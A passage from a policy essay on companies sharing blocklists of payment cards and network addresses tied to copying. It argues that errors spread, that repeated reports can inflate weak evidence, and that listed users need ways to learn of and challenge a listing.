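Sharing a warning can also spread a mistake. Suppose one provider shares a list of 1,000 payment cards it has linked to copying, but 100 of them belong to honest customers. If four other providers block every card on the list, those customers lose access to five services because of one company's error. Winning an appeal at the first provider won't restore their access elsewhere unless that provider sends a correction and the others act on it.

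Repeated reports can make weak evidence look strong. If a second provider blocks a card only because it is on the shared list, then reports the block, a third might think two companies had independently caught the same person. Each entry should therefore say who made the original observation and what the evidence was. Entries for network addresses also need an expiry date, because a proxy service may give up an address that an honest customer later receives.

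The receiving company should treat a listing as a reason to examine its own records, and suspend the account only if those records support the accusation. This would take longer than automatic blocking and give some copiers more time. But it could let one company's evidence correct another's mistake, which is the main advantage of having several companies watch. The safeguards that Just Security describes in the July bill address abuse of the antitrust protection, but don't give listed users a right to learn about the listing or challenge it.
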